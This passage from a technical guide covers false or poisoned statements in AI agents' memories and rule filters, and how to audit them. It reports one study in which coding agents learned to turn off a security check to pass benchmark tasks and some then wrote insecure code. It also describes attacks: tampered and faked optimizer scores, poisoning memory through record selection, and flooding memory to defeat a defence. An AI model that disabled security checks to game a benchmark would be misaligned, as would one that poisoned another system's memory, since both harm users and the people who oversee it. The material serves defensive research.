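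Tampering with the score can be more damaging than planting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with one that rewarded harm, while still telling the optimizer to improve helpfulness. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by up to 48 points. In a separate attack, they kept the real score but wrote fake scores into the requests, which raised the share by up to 23 points. Marking where each request began and ended reduced that rise to 7 points without lowering the helpfulness score. The researchers suggest detecting a tampered score by comparing several independent measures and investigating when they disagree, but they haven't tested this.

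Poisoned validation items are especially hard to notice because the filter works as intended. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave self-modifying coding agents benchmark tasks that the agents could pass only by turning off a security check. Agents that learned to do this scored higher, and some agents then also wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. The contamination often survived further development on clean benchmarks. Developers should therefore check what each validation item requires, test accepted instructions on unrelated clean tasks, and be prepared to restore a version from before the poisoning.

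Roesner and Kohno's attack succeeded against the Darwin Gödel Machine only after they changed one of its internal prompts, which had instructed it to make general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Such an instruction is a simple precaution, though the other two systems in the study were vulnerable without any change to their prompts.

Checking that each stored record is genuine isn't enough either. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemForm* that genuine records of successful tasks can still produce bad memories if an attacker influences which ones the agent keeps. Suppose a shop's records include many small refunds that needed no approval and a few large ones that did. An agent that keeps only the small ones may conclude that refunds never need approval, even though every record it kept is true. In some cases, processing the same records in a different order changed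 the agent's later behaviour. All six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, were vulnerable to some extent, and the defences worked only partially. A developer can at least choose records by a fixed rule and generate the statement again with the records in a different order.

Several defences look for records that don't fit the rest. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats disagreement as a warning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15%. However, agreement between records is good evidence only if the records are independent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by adding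 so many consistent false records that they become the majority.

Asking a model how trustworthy a record looks is also unreliable. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), one such filter rejected every record, including the harmless ones, while another gave 54 poisoned records a perfect trust score. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) reports that a confidently worded false record scored 0.96 out of 1 for reliability.

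Singh's remedy is to limit trust by source. Each record gets one score for its source and another for its content, and the system uses the lower one. If a developer gives unknown web pages a source score of 0.2, a record from such a page can't score above 0.2, however it is worded. When an attacker flooded the memory with false records, this rule kept the attack's success rate at 0%, compared with 100% for simple systems without it. But the tests covered only attempts to overwrite a stored fact, and the rule can't stop false information from a trusted source.

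The system also has to track where information came from after a model rewrites it, which Singh discusses but didn't build. As *MemLineage* (2026) explains, a model's summary of a poisoned page is a genuine summary by the model, and its text alone may not distinguish it from a harmless one. The source score should therefore carry over to the summary and to any rule based on it.

Keeping this history also lets a system withdraw what it has already accepted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system that links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill until it has been repaired. *MemGuard* stores each record with the results of earlier checks, its conflicts with other records, and how often the agent has used it. It did better than the strongest earlier memory method in all 16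 combinations of model and benchmark. A version that checked records only once gained less, so continuing to judge records after accepting them seems to help.

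## Audit whether the accepted statements are true

A filter with clean data and an accurate score can still accept false statements, because it selects for usefulness. You can estimate how many with simple arithmetic, but you can only measure the number by labelling a sample of the accepted statements as true or false.

### The false share after filtering

Suppose a share f of the candidates is false, true candidates pass at a rate t, and false candidates pass at a rate u. The share of accepted statements that are false is then

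fu / (fu + (1 − f)t).

If 40 of 100 candidate statements are false and a filter keeps half of the true ones, it accepts 30 true statements. The number of false statements it accepts depends on how they affect the validation tasks.

| Effect of the false statements | Rate at which they pass | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hurt the task | 10% | 30 | 4 | 12% |
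| They don't affect it | 50% | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| They help | 60% | 30 | 24 | 44% |

The number of false statements falls in every row, but the accepted list becomes more trustworthy only if false statements pass the filter at a lower rate than true ones. A stricter threshold that halves both pass rates loses half of the true statements that were previously accepted and doesn't change the share of accepted statements that are false.

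In practice, false candidates differ in how they affect the task. Suppose 20 of the 40 false statements hurt it, 15 don't affect it and 5 help. The filter keeps on average 2, 7.5 and 3 of these, respectively, so the false share of all statements falls from 40% to 29%. Filtering also changes which false statements survive, as the harmful share of them falls from half to 16%. A second round with the same pass rates would lower the false share only from 29% to 28%, while discarding half of the remaining true statements.

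Parab and colleagues tested their list-transforming system, which ran on GPT-4o, and in about 66% of the trials no correct rule reached the programming step. The system still solved the one held-out example in 44% of those trials, compared with 96% of the others. By the formula, 47% of the successes were therefore achieved without a correct rule. The researchers' own figure is similar: 45.4% of the programs that passed the held-out example failed when judged against the true rule. Counting only trials whose program also solved every training example would reduce the 47% to 29%, so checking more examples helps, but a large minority of the successes would still be based on a false rule.

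### Few studies have labelled accepted rules

No published study appears to have mixed rules that passed a validation filter with rejected ones and had people label them all without knowing the filter's verdicts. According to recent surveys, the question is also neglected more widely. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that agents that learn by reflection decide for themselves which lessons to store, with no separate check that the lessons are true. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls quality checks on such memories necessary but "still underdeveloped".

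In Zhu and colleagues' study, people checked which of the lessons accepted by the reviewing models were correct. By the formula, the models must have accepted about 12% of the incorrect lessons and 82% of the correct ones. However, the models reviewed the lessons without testing them on any tasks.

*HaluMem* (2025) is a benchmark with human-checked labels for what memory systems extract and update. *Beyond Static Summarization* uses two of HaluMem's measures: accuracy, which measures whether the stored entries are correct, and integrity, the share of true facts that the system stored. An audit needs both, because a system can raise its accuracy by storing very little. But the benchmark covers facts about users, not general rules that a filter has accepted or rejected.

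The most exact labels come from Yang and Shi's *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026). They asked models for claims about how changes to a neural network's design affect its accuracy, such as that one change helps less when a certain connection is missing. A published table contains the results for every design in the collection, so a program can check each claim exactly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote about 30 claims per run and chose 10 in a separate call. Among claims about how a change's effect depends on the current setting of the part being changed, 93% of those it kept were true, compared with 78% of those it dropped. For claims about interactions between two active parts of the network, the figures were 77% and 64%.

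Selection reduced the false share here, though Sonnet chose claims by judgment, without any validation tasks. It's unclear how selection achieved this. The prompt asked for claims that Sonnet considered at least 55% likely and expected other models to doubt. But when the researchers separately asked Sonnet for its probabilities, it rated only 27% of the kept claims at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of the dropped ones.

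Yang and Shi also had an optimizer rewrite the instructions for generating and selecting claims so that a language model would rate the claims higher for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and benchmark. For Sonnet on the network designs, it fell from 79% to 43%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim as too obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. The experiment used only one optimized set of instructions, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but the result shows that a selection process can raise its score while making the output much less true.

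### How truth and usefulness come apart

A model can often answer correctly from a text that contains errors. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared background texts written by three language models with Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program called DPR. It used 500 questions that people had typed into Google and 500 examples from conversations about Wikipedia topics. For each one, a model used the text to write an answer. An automatic check then compared the text with retrieved evidence. It also compared answers to the Google questions with the correct answers, and answers in the conversations with evidence. In the results reported here, the models wrote the background texts without first seeing examples.

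| Source of the text | Questions: factual texts | Questions: valid answers | Conversations: factual texts | Conversations: valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 97.8% | 36.9% | 92.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 42.0% | 89.5% | 63.5% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 43.4% | 88.5% | 59.8% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 32.5% | 77.9% | 57.0% |

On the questions, ChatGPT's texts were 14 points less factual than the Wikipedia passages but led to 6.5 points more valid answers. The researchers conclude that lower factuality did not significantly hinder the tasks.

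However, the Wikipedia passages were also less relevant to the questions, and an accurate passage about the wrong subject doesn't contain the answer. Among the texts by language models, the more factual ones tended to produce more valid answers, although the correlation was weak (0.15 for questions and 0.24 for conversations, where 1 would be perfect). FLAN-T5 wrote the least factual texts and had the fewest valid answers on both benchmarks. So accuracy did help, but much less than one might expect, at least for these models, which date from 2023 or earlier.

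False statements do far more harm when the answer depends directly on them. Random conclusions in GPT-4's rule library, for example, ruined its accuracy on puzzles.

In a stranger example, Zhang and colleagues either removed the datasets' names from MLCopilot's prompts or made them false by swapping them between tasks.

| Names in the prompt | HPO-B (higher is better) | PD1 (higher is better) | HyperFD (lower is better) |
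|---|---|---|---|
| True | 81.59 ± 0.94 | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 59.74 ± 1.89 |
| None | 77.43 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.06 | 68.42 ± 10.01 |
| Swapped | 75.80 ± 3.01 | 1.43 ± 0.05 | 62.52 ± 3.92 |

False names had a better mean score than no names on two of the three benchmarks, but only the difference on PD1 is clearly larger than the spreads. On HyperFD, the gap is about 6 places, but the spread without names is 10. True names had the best mean on every benchmark. A filter that tests usefulness normally compares results with and without a statement. On PD1, such a test would have accepted the false names, and only a comparison with the true names would have shown that the false ones did worse.

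True statements can also do harm. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attributed 70 of the failures to a wrong item in memory, 86 to valid items that the agent applied in the wrong situation (41) or misused (45), and 28 to overlooking a better item. The other 171 had no visible link to memory. A usefulness test would count all of these failures against the memory, including the 86 in which the item was valid. The study doesn't measure what share of the memory was false, because it labelled failures rather than stored items and so missed any false lesson that never caused a failure.

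### Claims that no validation task touches

One possible shift is towards false statements that are irrelevant to the validation tasks. Whether this happens depends on the acceptance rule. A filter that tests statements one at a time and requires a higher score should reject an irrelevant statement, unless the score rises by chance. But if the filter scores a whole batch, or keeps any statement that doesn't lower the score, irrelevant statements pass easily whether or not they are true.

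One question in *Beyond Factuality* was who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA's text named the right songwriter, Billy Hill, and the answer was correct, although the text contained errors in details that the question didn't ask about. FLAN-T5's text named Irving Berlin, and the answer was wrong. A filter that checks only the answers would catch the wrong songwriter but accept the errors in LLaMA's text.

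Lessons from rare situations are especially likely to go untested. Jayaram and colleagues collected 290 lessons from 147 runs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and merged them into 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson. If a guideline applies to one task in 147, there is a 71% chance that it applies to none of 50 validation tasks. Even if it applies to one, the result may be weak evidence, since about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs.

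Discarding the rare guidelines would be a poor solution. The full set raised the agent's success rate by 9.5 points, while a summary of 12 general rules raised it by only 2.9. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare guidelines, so the statements that are hardest to test may also be among the most valuable.

These cases make the shift plausible, but no study seems to have measured whether untested claims make up a larger share of the false statements after filtering than before. A developer can check this by recording which validation tasks each candidate applies to.

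### Claims too vague to be wrong

"Delivery times can vary" is true of every shop but too vague to be useful. A usefulness test should reject such a statement because it gives the model nothing to act on. MLCopilot's post-validation seemed to remove many vague guidelines, but nobody counted them. A filter based on truth labels tends to accept vague statements because evidence hardly ever contradicts them. Raising its threshold could therefore leave a list of statements that are nearly all true but contain very little information.

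No study seems to have counted vague statements before and after filtering. The closest measurement comes from Yang and Shi, who also had Sonnet select the 10 claims most likely to be true. These claims were about as accurate as those selected with their main prompt (82% true, against 83%), but less informative. Each run contained an average of 3.6 true claims that other models had considered less than 50% likely, compared with 5.2 for the main prompt. The selection also left out all 76 of the model's claims about interactions between two active parts, 35 of which were true. All the claims in this study were specific, so the selection favoured more expected claims rather than vaguer ones.

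Developers can try to keep the model from writing vague statements. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model to avoid vague advice and state a concrete check or action. During an audit, reviewers can ask what observation would prove a statement wrong. If nobody can think of one, the statement shouldn't count as true.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Many filters treat repetition as a sign of truth. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are false, and the model repeats 10 of the false claims and 50 of the true ones every time it answers. Keeping only these 60 claims lowers the false share from 40% to 17%, but asking the same model again will not expose the 10 false claims that remain.

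Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. They also tested a detector that measures how much the samples disagree. Given a wrong and a right answer, it identified the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the error was not self-consistent, but only 36% to 54% of the time when it was. Guessing would achieve 50%.

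Three studies support the warning. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak relationship between agreement and correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only strengthens the majority for it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates a model's stable preference for a wrong answer from any further correlation between its errors, and finds that the preference doesn't fully explain frontier models' agreement on wrong answers.

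Reasoning before answering seems to make errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from an average of 37% to 14%.

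These experiments all concern answers to questions, and none measures how many accepted rules or lessons are self-consistent errors. The risk is also different for a filter that uses the task score. If a model already acts as though a false statement were true, writing the statement down may not change its behaviour, so the filter treats it like any other statement that has no effect on the validation tasks. Filters that rely on repetition, or on the same model's review, are more directly exposed to these errors. For example, many of IBM's runs produced the faulty advice on fetching lists page by page.

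A second model can help audit the statements. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also improved detection in all 16 of their comparisons by adding signals from another model. But a model may accept an error it would not have made itself, as most of the judges in Iyengar's data did with many wrong answers in mathematics. Models can help sort the statements, but the final labels should come from people or records that show whether each statement is true.

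### How to run an audit

An audit requires the rejected statements as well as the accepted ones, so developers have to plan for it before they run the filter.

1. Save every candidate with its score, its verdict, and the records it came from. The records often contain evidence against a false lesson. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a rule told an agent that it had finished a task once an object was beside a lit lamp, although the run behind the rule contradicted this.
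2. Merge statements that mean the same thing. In one experiment by Yang and Shi, 240 selected claims contained only 93 distinct ones. Allowing for this repetition made the confidence interval for their main result three times as wide.
3. Decide what counts as false before anyone starts labelling. One claim in the same study was right about the direction of an effect on all three datasets, but counted as false because on one of them the effect fell 0.07 points short of the required 2. It's useful to mark such near misses separately, and to have another label for statements that are too vague to judge.
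4. Draw random samples from the accepted and the rejected statements, shuffle them together, and hide the scores and verdicts. Have two people label each statement independently, and record how often they agree before they settle their differences.
5. Calculate the false share of each sample with a confidence interval, and estimate how many true statements the filter rejected.
6. Repeat the audit with tasks of a different kind from those in the validation set.

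Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Even if all 30 statements in a sample are true, almost 10% of the accepted statements could still be false. Labelling mistakes matter most when false statements are rare. If 2% of statements are false and labellers get 5% of both true and false statements wrong, they will label about 7% as false.

### A worked audit of 1,000 statements

Suppose a shop's model has written 1,000 distinct statements about handling returns. The filter tests them in batches and keeps a batch if it raises the task score. It accepts 400 statements and rejects 600. The developer has people label 100 from each group.

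| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Labelled | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| False in the sample | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| False share (95% interval) | 18% (12–27%) | 45% (36–55%) | about 34% |
| Estimated false statements | 72 | 270 | 342 |
| Estimated true statements | 328 | 330 | 658 |

The overall false share is 34%, not 63 out of 200, because the rejected group is larger and each of its labels represents more statements. The filter roughly halved the false share, from 34% overall to 18% among accepted statements. The gap between the accepted and rejected groups is 27 points, with an interval from 14 to 39, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. But the filter also rejected about 330 true statements, with an interval from about 270 to 390, which is half of all the true statements.

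The developer then checks which of the 100 accepted statements applied to at least one validation task. Of the 60 that did, 4 are false, compared with 14 of the 40 that were never tested. The 35% error rate among the untested statements is almost the same as before filtering, although with so few statements the interval runs from 22% to 50%. The filter seems to have worked well where it had relevant tasks and hardly at all elsewhere. A stricter threshold would mostly discard more true statements, so a better fix would be to write validation tasks for the situations that the untested statements describe.

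All the validation requests came from private customers. For the last step, the developer collects requests from businesses, which have different return rights, and asks the labellers to judge the same 100 accepted statements for these customers. Nine of the 82 statements that were true for private customers are false for businesses, so the false share rises to 27% (interval 19% to 36%). The developer could find out which of these errors affect the assistant's decisions by running it on the business requests with and without the statements. The nine statements are still worth keeping for private customers, so the developer can limit each one to those customers and put the new wording through the filter as a new candidate, with business requests included in the validation set.
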